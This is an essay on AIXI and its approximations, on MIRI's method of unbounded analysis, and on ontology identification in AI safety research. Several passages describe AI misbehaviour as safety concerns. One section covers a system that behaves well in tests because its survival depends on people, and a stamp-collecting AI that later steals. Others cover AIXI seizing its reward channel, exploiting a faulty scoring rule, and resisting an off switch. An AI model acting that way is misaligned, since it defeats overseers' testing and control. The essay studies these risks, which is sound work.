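Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable by constructing an adversarial environment. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the actions the first program outputs, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment predicts every percept correctly, so AIXI never lowers its weight. If the environment's program has 20 bits, AIXI expects a deviation to yield at least $2^{-20}$ of the maximum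 reward, or about a millionth. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, the reward it expects from carrying on eventually falls below a millionth, and it deviates. This contradicts the assumption that the first program computes AIXI's policy.

It follows that AIXI can't consider the hypothesis that it shares the world with another AIXI. Such a world would be an environment that contains a second AIXI, gives it the first agent's actions as percepts, and returns its actions to the first agent as observations. This environment always responds, so its probabilities add up to one. Lower estimates are then enough to compute the probabilities exactly, because the probability of each percept is one minus the sum of the others. If the environment belonged to AIXI's hypothesis class, a program could therefore run it and read off AIXI's actions, which would contradict the theorem.

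AIXI's prior thus gives the true environment no weight in this case, so none of the learning guarantees apply. AIXI might still predict well if some computable hypothesis comes close enough to the true environment. Still, a theory of ideal agents that doesn't cover a meeting between two of them has an awkward gap. Researchers have had to change the class of environments to close it, as in later work on limit-computable reflective agents.

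### AIXItl: computable, but far too slow

Hutter proposed a computable agent, AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. These programs are policies rather than environments. In every cycle, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Programs that overestimate their reward would otherwise be chosen, so AIXItl first searches for proofs up to a set length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate. This search requires a formal logic, a description of a universal Turing machine within it, and a proof system.

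Hutter concludes that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The qualifier "effectively" is needed because the comparison covers only agents whose estimates come with a proof. A program that acts brilliantly is excluded if nobody can prove that its estimates are sound, and it is hard to see how one would prove this for a large neural network.

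AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l = 100$, there are about $10^{30}$ programs, and a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. With $l = 1{,}000$, which is only 125 characters of text, there are more than $10^{300}$ programs. AIXItl is therefore computable but too slow to use. Like AIXI, it is also outside the class of programs it considers, since it needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle and they need at most $t$.

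*From AGI to ASI* notes that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. This guarantee may have little practical value. In AIXItl, for example, each extra bit of program length doubles the computation required.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first version of AIXI that anyone could run. This version replaces both halves of AIXI, the planning and the mixture of programs, with methods that need less computation.

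The full expectimax tree quickly becomes too large to search, so Veness and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples only some of its paths. The search repeatedly draws a possible future from the agent's model, follows it to the horizon and averages the rewards found along each branch. Most draws go to branches that have done well so far, but some go to branches that have hardly been tried. With enough draws, the averages converge to the true expected values. They also update the model inside each imagined future, so the search accounts for what the agent would have learned by then, which preserves AIXI's way of exploring.

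For learning, they used context-tree weighting, an existing data compression method. Instead of all programs, it uses trees that predict the next bit from the last few. One tree might give a 1 a probability of 0.9 if the last bit was a 1, and otherwise look one bit further back before predicting. There are 5 such trees that look at most two bits back, 677 for four bits and 458,330 for five. Smaller trees get more weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor. The method computes the weighted average over all the trees exactly, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to the trees' maximum depth.

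Veness and colleagues adapt Solomonoff's error bound to any such mixture. If $S$ is the total expected squared error over the first $n$ cycles, then

$$S \le \min_{\rho}\,\bigl\{\ln(1/w_\rho) + D_n(\mu \,\|\, \rho)\bigr\},$$

where $w_\rho$ is the weight of model $\rho$ and $D_n$ is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true environment $\mu$ over those cycles. The true environment needn't be in the class. If some model comes close to it, the agent predicts well, and if the agent keeps predicting badly, no model in the class was any good.

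The test problems included mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a Pac-Man game in which the agent can't see the whole maze. Veness and colleagues called the results encouraging. In 2008 Legg had still found no practical algorithm that came from the theory and had entered mainstream use, so a single agent that learned several different games from scratch was real progress.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, claims that the agent largely preserves AIXI's generality. This seems overstated. The agent can use the same code for any problem, but its context tree bases each prediction on only a fixed number of recent bits. It can't count without limit, compute the digits of π or use anything that happened before those bits, all of which short programs can do.

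### Networks trained on random programs

In another approach to universal prediction, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs, so that their weights would encode an approximation of the Solomonoff prior. The trained network does not have to search through programs.

The method relies on logarithmic loss. When training examples come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each one appears. Random bits fed to a universal machine produce programs with the frequencies that define the Solomonoff prior. A network with enough capacity, trained perfectly on enough of the machine's output, would therefore match the Solomonoff prior up to the limits on length and running time. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions of sufficient capacity and perfect training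 unrealistic.

Their machine had seven instructions and 200 memory cells, and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They trained several types of network in three sizes for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each. Larger networks predicted better. All the networks beat a loose benchmark derived from the lengths of shortened versions of the generating programs. Errors grew with the length of the generating program, as expected for an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

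The networks did less well outside their training conditions. A separate experiment used sources for which context-tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) matched the optimum on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, while the LSTM, an older type of network, did better. Training on random programs also slightly improved Transformers' accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

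### What a small average error can hide

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what remains of Solomonoff's guarantee when a predictor only comes close to the ideal mixture. Let $\eta$ be its excess loss in bits, totalled over the whole sequence and averaged over environments according to their prior weights. Under the same average, the extra squared error is at most of the order of $\eta$. For a single environment $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, the bound is much looser:

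$$S \le 1.1\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

If an environment has a weight of $2^{-30}$, the ideal mixture has a total error of at most 21. For an approximate predictor with an excess loss of only 0.01 bits, the bound is nearly 12 million.

Li and Teng prove that errors of the order of the bound, $\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$, are possible in infinitely many computable environments. They start with a predictor that equals the ideal mixture and choose an opening string that the target environment always produces but to which the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$. They then replace the next $N$ predictions after that string with coin tosses, which adds at most $qN$ bits to the average loss. With $q = 2^{-30}$, an average excess of 0.01 bits is enough to ruin more than ten million predictions in a row. A learned predictor can therefore score almost perfectly on average and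 still be useless in a particular rare environment. If the test environments differ from the training mix, but none is more than $C$ times as common as before, the excess is only of the order of $\log C + C\eta$, which is a reason to add important but rare cases to the training data.

Planning makes prediction errors worse, because an agent chooses which predictions it will depend on. Suppose the training data come from an agent that pulled lever R once in a thousand times. A model can be badly wrong about R while barely raising its average loss, and if it overestimates R's reward, a planner will pull R. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that the two kinds of rarity can multiply. If the planner's choices make some history up to $\kappa$ times as likely as it was in the training data, the excess error can reach the order of $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$.

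He also gives a more encouraging bound, averaged over environments. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta/2},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of entering a branch that the policy makes more than $c$ times as likely as it was in training. With $c = 100$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the second term is about 0.06. The first term is the hard one to keep small, since nothing stops a planner from preferring branches that the training data never reached.

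### Language models as approximations of AIXI

In July 2026, Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, an organisation that uses variants of AIXI to study the safety of advanced AI. It holds that large language models are the best known approximation of AIXI, and that researchers lack a theory of what these models do. It also expects agents that keep learning from reward over long periods to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though it accepts that this claim needs a more rigorous form.

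Calling language models the best known approximation only compares them with the alternatives, which are weak. AIXItl is too slow to run in practice, and a mixture of context trees can't follow an argument. The claim could therefore be true even if language models were a poor approximation.

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that the resemblance is closer than this. Language models train on the same logarithmic loss as their own networks, on a very wide range of sources, and can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt, as a Bayesian mixture would. Human text also suits the tasks people care about better than the output of random programs does. But the ideal predictor for human text is a mixture that weights sources by how often they appear in that text, not by how simple they are. A short program whose output nobody writes down has a large weight in the Solomonoff prior and almost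 none in this mixture.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison. They argue that next-word training fits whatever probabilities the data supply and can't by itself produce a mixture weighted by program length. This argument doesn't work as a general objection, because the same training does produce such a mixture when the data come from random programs. Their stronger evidence is an experiment in which they gave 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a class of 177,591 programs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each next digit.

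The test compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the code's probability, so it needs at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, more bits than the code to encode the sequence. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit, needing between 4.5 and 128 more bits than the code, with a median of 36.5. On streams of 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit but kept growing for others.

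A mixture that gives the code a smaller weight, here between about 1/100 and 1/8,000, should have a shortfall that levels off. The results for those three models are therefore compatible with some broad mixture, though they don't show that program length determines its weights. A shortfall that keeps growing is not compatible with any mixture that contains the code. Part of the failure may come from the format, because the models also gave probability to continuations that weren't digits. Zenil and colleagues regard the newest systems, such as Fable and Astra, as better candidates because these systems combine language models with explicit program-building.

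Supporting the claim properly would require testing language models on long sequences that short programs generate but that are rare in human text. If the models approximate Solomonoff induction, their total error should level off at a value that depends on the program's length and not on how familiar its output is. Suwandi points out that existing work on the connection doesn't establish that any deployed predictor has the small excess loss his bounds assume. Even establishing this would cover only prediction, and AIXI also needs reliable forecasts of how the environment would respond to actions it has never taken. A model trained on transcripts learns which actions people usually took along with what followed. Suwandi notes that modelling the two together doesn't guarantee that the model's forecasts remain accurate when an agent starts choosing the actions itself.

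## The test of unlimited computing power

AIXItl, Monte Carlo AIXI and the networks trained on random programs all approximate an existing formula, but for many other problems in AI, nobody has a formula to approximate. In *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on method in AI safety research, Yudkowsky distinguishes the two cases by asking whether anyone can specify a procedure that would solve the problem on a computer as large as needed. If so, the problem has an unbounded solution, and the remaining task is to find a bounded one, which a real computer can run. Chess has both kinds of solution. But Yudkowsky writes that we don't know what program to write for "a nice AI", even for a computer too large to exist.

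AIXI is a borderline case because it solves an unusually broad problem using unlimited computing power. *AIXI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares the model to a perfect rolling sphere, which is unrealistic but necessary to understand before dealing with anything more complicated.

### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In the 1830s, the showman Johann Mälzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that supposedly played chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), the writer Edgar Allan Poe concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine like Charles Babbage's calculating machine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent can do as he likes.

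Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) shows in a single paragraph how a machine could play perfectly. The machine considers every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. (Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.) It then works backwards from the final positions to find which moves force a win or at least a draw. The next move doesn't have to follow necessarily from the position, and the machine doesn't have to know what the opponent will do, because it has considered every possible move by both sides.

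Shannon also worked out how long this search would take. With about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a game, there are $10^{120}$ games to consider. He estimated that a machine checking a million a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its opening move, which is a large understatement, since his own figures give about $3 \times 10^{106}$. The rest of his paper is about playing tolerably well with real computers. The machine still searches, but it stops after a few moves and estimates how good each position is, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn.

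IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. This took further ideas as well as faster machines. One idea was alpha-beta pruning, which skips parts of the search that can't change the choice of move. If one of the opponent's replies already makes a move worse than an alternative, the program needn't look at the other replies.

Faster gears would not have helped Poe, because he didn't know what they should do. Yudkowsky thinks the most obvious reason Shannon did better is that Turing, Alonzo Church and others had by then worked out what computation is. Shannon himself criticises Poe's assumption that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins, which led Poe to take the Turk's occasional defeats as a sign of a human player. The assumption is badly wrong for real machines but nearly right with unlimited computing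 power. Shannon specifies perfect play in a paragraph, and needs the rest of his paper to explain how a real machine could play even decently.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tells the same story in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which explains how the institute chose its research problems. The argument that he and Yudkowsky build on it has three premises:

1. If nobody can write a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can knowingly write one that solves it with less.
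2. People who can't write that program are confused about the problem, and a faster computer wouldn't help them.
3. Removing the confusion helps people build real systems.

Soares concludes that researchers should look for problems we still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if we had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal.

### What counts as writing the program

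The program must be complete, even if nobody can run it. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that an ideal chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move. The philosopher gives this goodness a Greek letter and writes a formal-looking paper about it. A programmer then writes code to display the board and read the opponent's moves, using random numbers as placeholders for the goodness of each move. When she tries to replace them with a module that calculates goodness, she finds that she has nothing to write. Yudkowsky adds that she could have found this out much sooner by trying to write the program on a whiteboard, without the display.

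There is nothing wrong with the symbol as such. Shannon uses one too: $f(P)$ is +1 if position $P$ is won, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if it is lost. The difference is that he gives a procedure for finding its value. In chess the procedure is the exhaustive search. In Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles, there is a much faster one. Write the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move has lost against perfect play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 matches give

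$$011,\quad 101,\quad 110,$$

with two ones in every column, so the player to move loses. The chess procedure is hopelessly slow and the Nim procedure takes seconds, but both define $f(P)$ completely.

The test has to allow more for AIXI than for chess, because no program can compute all of AIXI's probabilities and then stop. Yudkowsky's definition of unbounded analysis allows for this by including some machines that could do more than any Turing machine. An oracle that reports whether programs halt is impossible to build, but every question put to it has a definite right answer. Questions to an oracle that reports how good a chess move is have no definite right answer until someone has thought of searching the game. Limiting the length and running time of AIXI's hypotheses, as Soares does, gives a program that finishes.

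Theorists can also hide a difficulty by giving it a term in a formula without saying how to calculate it. AIXI's formula does not account for actions that damage the agent's own hardware, such as dropping an anvil on it. Someone might add a term for "the expected utility of everything that changes or destroys the agent's hardware", but without a way to calculate that term, the program would still not handle those actions.

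A third mistake is to assume the difficulty away. For example, someone studying how an agent could trust a successor it has built might assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be bigger than its successor, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable as the agent. Yudkowsky considers a paper that was too easy to write a warning sign of both mistakes. He advises stating exactly what the solution left out and requiring the next one to include it.

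### The indestructible box

To show how much AIXI settles, Soares imagines an indestructible box that shows a series of pictures, asks questions about each one and scores the answers for accuracy. We know how to write a program that would become very good at answering, namely a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its hypotheses about the box.

If every question has a yes-or-no answer, Solomonoff's limit on mistakes still applies, because each score reveals the right answer. If some program of $\ell$ bits, within the limits on length and running time, would answer every question correctly, an agent that always gives the answer with more weight makes at most $\ell$ mistakes. With a program of a million bits (125 kilobytes), the agent makes at most a million mistakes, however many pictures it is shown.

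The same brute-force program would work if the box contained a conversation, a chess opponent or a simulated car, without being told which. It treats each hypothesis as a sealed machine that takes in actions and puts out scores, tries different actions on it, and reads the scores. This is why any task of maximising a reward is among the problems AIXI settles, provided that the reward arrives through a channel the agent can't tamper with.

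The walls matter because the program never checks how a hypothesis produces the score. If the agent could break open the box, the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to rewire it to give full marks forever. Solid walls protect the scoring mechanism but can't correct a faulty scoring rule. If the rule has a bug that awards full marks for some string of nonsense, the program will eventually find that string and use it. Brute force therefore solves the problem of getting high scores from the box, which is the same as understanding pictures only if the scores are right.

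We could write the program and still not be sure that it does well. In the picture box, an agent that makes a mistake loses one point and learns something. But in environment C of the two-lever example, one pull of lever R forfeits all later reward, and an agent whose prior gives C too much weight will never pull R, even if C is not the real environment. Soares says only that we understand "roughly speaking" how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force, and the results on bad priors show that he needs the qualification.

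### Sorting problems by AIXI's assumptions

Yudkowsky states the conditions under which AIXI counts as a solution. The agent has unlimited computing power, but its environment doesn't. The agent never has to modify itself. A barrier between the agent and its environment lets only actions out and only sensory information in. The agent's goal is to maximise a reward that arrives with that information. Yudkowsky writes that, under these conditions, there is a simple Python program that we would expect to behave superintelligently. The table sorts eight problems by which of these conditions they meet.

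| Problem | AIXI's assumptions | Unbounded solution in 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing perfect chess | Keeps all of them, and the agent knows the rules in advance | Yes, since 1950 |
| Answering questions for an indestructible box | Keeps all of them | Yes |
| Exploring a sealed environment with fatal actions | Keeps all of them | We can write the agent, but its success depends on its prior |
| Making as much diamond as possible | Breaks the assumption of a reward signal | No |
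| Keeping one's own computer from harm | Breaks the barrier | No |
| Playing against an equally powerful agent | Breaks the assumption that the environment has less computing power than the agent | No, but partial answers followed in 2016 |
| Building a more capable successor with the same goals | Breaks the assumption that the agent never modifies itself | No |
| Betting on the result of a calculation too long to run | Breaks the assumption of unlimited computing power | The problem disappears, because the agent can run the calculation |

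Which problems remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power can change as research advances. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) lists recent progress on agents that reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. That work used reflective oracles, idealised devices on which Kim and Lee later relied.

The last row exposes a weakness in the test. We don't know how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it can't check, but an agent with unlimited computing power could check them. A researcher who applied only this test would therefore have excluded the problem, although MIRI worked on it for years. Soares's wider question, about what we still couldn't solve if the challenge were simpler, leaves room for the problem because computing power is only one of the things we can simplify.

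### Networks that nobody specified

Trained neural networks look like counterexamples to the claim that we must be able to solve a problem in principle before we can solve it in practice. They hold conversations and drive cars, yet nobody first wrote down what makes a conversation good or, in Hutter's example, what counts as driving well.

In a footnote to *MIRI's Approach*, Soares describes deep learning as a powerful tool for problems that we already knew how to brute-force but that had been wildly intractable until a few years before. This fits the way engineers train networks. To train one to recognise objects, they collect correctly labelled pictures and adjust the network to reduce its error score. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, a problem that Solomonoff had shown in 1964 how to solve with unlimited computing power. The engineers replaced "converse well"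 with a score, which gave them a problem that unlimited computing power could solve. They still had to find out by trial whether a network with a good score also converses well.

Such a network solves the original problem if a solution only has to pass enough tests, but not if it requires knowing why the system works. Either way, the answer is the same on an unlimited computer. The premise survives as long as one applies the same standard to both computers, because a program that works on a small computer also works on a large one. But the premise is a poor guide to what engineers will manage to build. In 2015, someone who couldn't have written a program for good conversation even on a computer the size of Jupiter had no grounds for concluding that machines would not soon converse well.

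The word "knowingly" therefore matters most, and Soares defends its importance with an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They had a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by random variation and selection) design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions did not use the board's capacitors, which human designers regard as essential. Instead, it used the tracks on the board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would not have worked elsewhere. Testing on a simulated board would not have revealed this flaw unless the simulation's programmers had thought to include radio waves.

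In a comment on Soares's post, jacob_cannell replied that the people likely to build advanced AI understand their methods well and can test it long before it becomes dangerous. They could start with a population of a hundred childlike AIs in a simulated world, breed from the safest, and keep checking as the systems grow. Another commenter answered that researchers understand how networks learn but not the solutions the networks find, and that safety depends on those solutions.

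A system that depends on people for its survival also has a reason to behave well in tests whatever it wants, and more testing doesn't fix this. A hundred successful trials are therefore much weaker evidence of its safety than they would be of a bridge's. A system also gains new options as it gains abilities. The discussion gives the example of an AI that collects stamps. While it is weak, it can only buy them, but later it could steal money to buy more or print its own. Observing it at the early stage gives us little evidence about which of the later options it would choose.

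I find no decisive winner in this exchange — the critics are right that theory without experiments misses things, too.

### Other reasons for failing to write the program

Some programs can't be written until somebody makes a decision. For example, somebody has to choose how a driving program should balance speed and safety, and people who disagree about that balance may understand the problem perfectly well. Chess doesn't raise this difficulty because its rules sharply define both the allowed moves and the goal, which is partly why Shannon chose it. Poe already knew what winning was and lacked only a method, so chess is a rather favourable example for the claim that conceptual work can close the gap.

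Jacob_cannell raised a different doubt, that unlimited computing power may itself cause the confusion. A planner with no limits will try to extend its model of the world into the far future, where there are so many possibilities that it is almost impossible to say which are good. Children, by contrast, start with a small model of the world and simple wants, and extend both together. Soares replied that having more computing power can't make a problem harder, because anyone with too much can leave the excess unused.

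Jacob_cannell then explained that he meant the difficulty of finding the right idea. Suppose the task is to simulate an infinite universe. A programmer with unlimited computing power may look for a way to compute all of it. The useful idea is the one behind some computer games, which compute only what the player can see, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the world. Both points seem right to me. Extra computing power never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, but it can lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place.

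Another commenter applied this to one of MIRI's own problems, how an AI could keep its concept of a carbon atom after discovering that atoms consist of smaller parts. The commenter suspected that the puzzle comes from thinking of intelligence as AIXI, which can replace its whole picture of the world with the most fundamental one. A system with limited resources can't do that, so it keeps several models, some coarse and some detailed, and uses the detailed ones only where the extra precision is worth the time. The problem is then to keep "carbon atom" in the coarse model matched to the right arrangement of particles in the detailed one. The commenter expected ordinary AI research to solve this, because any general AI would need it.

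This changes the problem without removing it, since someone still has to say what counts as the right match. But it shows that a failure to write the program may partly come from how someone posed the problem. Yudkowsky grants, for example, that a puzzle about agents that reason by formal proof might not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and he asks anyone who thinks so to show how probabilities resolve it.

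### Whether theory reaches real machines

Shannon's practical program works like his perfect one, except that it estimates the value of a position instead of searching to the end of the game. *MIRI's Approach* adds other cases where theory came early and proved useful, such as Turing's and Church's work on computation and Kolmogorov's on probability. In the discussion, Soares also points to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of facts using many improvised rules. Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent networks of probabilities, which replaced a whole class of these rules, even though the systems' builders could have argued that the world is too messy for anything but complicated rules of thumb.

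Jacob_cannell remembered that history differently. He recalled that Pearl's methods took over quickly in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-built systems dominated most others for decades, including computer vision and speech recognition. By 2015 neural networks were replacing them in most areas, but he believed that most robot controllers were still hand-built. He compared AI with computer graphics, where a few simple principles support a huge number of special-case approximations, and where people judge a new technique by trying it. Some practical work also came before any general theory. In 1914, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, for which he needed only explicit rules for that one ending.

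AIXI itself is weak evidence that theory leads to efficient methods. Monte Carlo AIXI began with the formula and simplified it, but got no further than small games. The networks that now write text and software did not come from narrowing down a list of all programs. However, Soares reports that the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was ripe to start work on general AI. That suggests AIXI gave them confidence that the problem was well posed, which is useful but far less than Shannon gave the builders of Deep Blue.

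In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, set out his doubts about this kind of research. He agreed that AIXI was an unsatisfying description of how an AI should reason, and accepted most of MIRI's reasons for thinking so. But he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete, principled description of this sort to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker recommendation than practical use, and he noted that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work. He thought that even if the research reached maturity, it had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10 per cent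 chance otherwise.

Dewey gave the lower figure because he preferred an alternative, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He drew on Paul Christiano's argument that such a system wouldn't need to understand human wishes perfectly. Even a vague understanding would include that people don't want it to kill them and do want it to ask when in doubt, and asking would correct many of its other mistakes. Dewey still thought 10 per cent was enough to justify funding some of MIRI's research, partly because hardly anyone else would do it.

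Soares replied that AIXI has had limited influence partly because it combines ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and searching a tree of possibilities. He also said that his concern was with early choices that look small but are hard to undo later, and that the research did not aim at bug-free code. He compared such choices to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later.

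A reviewer of MIRI's papers objected that real agents will use rules of thumb, so puzzles about perfect logical reasoners won't affect them. Soares answered that if the rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work too well either. I don't think this follows in general, because people use rules of thumb to reason about themselves every day and mostly manage. Soares accepts that humans more or less trust themselves, and describes his research as an attempt to turn that observation into a theory.

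In the same comments, he says that neither side expected people to have a principled understanding of the first AI systems smarter than humans. The real disagreement was that Soares was more pessimistic about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. That hope has not been borne out, since the most capable systems of 2026 come from machine learning on a massive scale. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) had already guessed that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", with a very different design from one built for safety from the start.

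Their success leaves open whether anyone can make them safe without a better theory, but it weakens the case for this one, because much of Dewey's remaining hope for it rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the systems of 2017. However, Li and Teng have since used Solomonoff's framework to show how a predictor with an excellent average score can fail completely in a rare environment. Dewey was looking for this kind of prediction about trained networks, though nobody has yet used it to repair one.

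### Which problems matter for safety

The test is useful for separating problems that need faster methods from problems that need a better definition, although the bet on a long calculation shows that it does so imperfectly. A much stronger claim is that the problems that would remain even with unlimited computing power are the ones that matter for safety.

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares narrows down the problems that the test identifies. He keeps only those that people can make mathematical progress on now, that other researchers are unlikely to solve in the course of making AI more capable, and that we couldn't safely leave to an AI. The last condition connects the chosen problems to safety, and whether a problem meets it is a judgement that the test can't settle.

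Some problems that matter for safety would count as solved under the test. One reviewer gave the example of Q-learning, a popular method that estimates the value of each action and assumes that the agent will later take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is then 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so on average it is 0.5 too high. Double Q-learning removes the error in this example by choosing the action with one set of estimates and reading its value from another. The reviewer feared that systems that reason could become overconfident in the same way, and wanted more research of this kind. With unlimited computing power one could calculate the values exactly, so the problem would pass the test. Soares agreed that the research was worthwhile but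 thought that the existing field would do it without MIRI's help.

A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can also be dangerous. AIXI would try to seize control of its reward channel if it could reach the channel. Yudkowsky nevertheless calls AIXI a watershed for safety research, because Hutter had specified it completely. When someone pointed out what AIXI would do, nobody could reply that they had meant a different design. This precision is useful even if AIXI never leads to a practical design.

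Yudkowsky makes a similar case about off switches, in remarks that Soares included with his 2016 comments. People used to joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. Progress begins when someone turns the joke into the precise problem of designing an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. The next step is to solve that problem assuming unlimited computing power, and a solution that works with real machine learning comes much later. The first proposal, by Stuart Armstrong, failed completely. Yudkowsky still counts it as a lot of progress, because anyone who has seen it fail knows that the problem is open and won't build a powerful system on the assumption that an off switch is easy to add.

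## Goals about the world instead of a reward signal

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and asks how to program it to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take apart anything to get the carbon. A chemist can define this goal in one line, so the difficulty of writing the program doesn't come from the vagueness of human values. *Ontology identification*, an encyclopedia entry on the same problem, simplifies it further by giving the agent unlimited computing power, a processor that nothing outside can interfere with, and a world without other agents like itself. This version of the problem keeps all of AIXI's assumptions except the reward signal.

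### Where AIXI's method stops

Soares divides the agent's work into three steps: building a model of the world from its percepts, predicting what would follow from each plan, and ranking the predicted futures. AIXI does the first two steps for percepts and ranks the futures by the rewards that its programs output. An agent built to make diamonds would instead have to rank futures by the number of diamonds, which the programs don't output.

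The designers know what a program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the agent's webcam, but they don't know how the program represents anything else. Two programs could predict the same pictures forever, one by tracking every atom in a room and the other by drawing the shapes and colours that the camera would see. Only the first would keep any record of carbon atoms.

If $w_q$ is the weight of program $q$ after the history so far, the score of a plan $a$ would be

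$$\sum_q w_q\, D(q, a),$$

where $D(q,a)$ is the amount of diamond that the plan would produce in the world that $q$ describes. AIXI supplies the weights, but nobody knows how to write $D$ for arbitrary programs. *Ontology identification* gives an extreme case, a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants predict the webcam's bits. $D$ would have to find these inhabitants, decode their thoughts, and hope that they had worked out how much diamond there is in our world.

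### Carbon after a change of physics

$D$ becomes easy to write if every hypothesis must use the same format. *Ontology identification* gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, an agent whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bound to it, and $D$ counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers also supply a rule that turns simulated light into webcam data.

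Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. We would want it to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and to keep making diamond. But none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that still fits the data describes a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

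Adding quantum universes to the list doesn't help if $D$ gives all of them the same value. They would then add the same amount to every plan's score, so they wouldn't affect which plan the agent chooses, and it would behave as if it considered them impossible.

Someone therefore has to redefine "carbon" whenever the physics changes, and *Ontology identification* reports that no formula for this is known. The old definition also leaves some cases open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same bonds. Whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond depends on what one wants diamond for, which no experiment can settle. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its description of a programmer also refers to classical atoms, it may no longer be able to identify them.

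Theories of fundamental physics rarely change, but a practical system would face the problem much earlier. It would represent an aeroplane by its wings rather than its atoms, and it might switch to a new representation of diamond just because the new one was faster to compute with.

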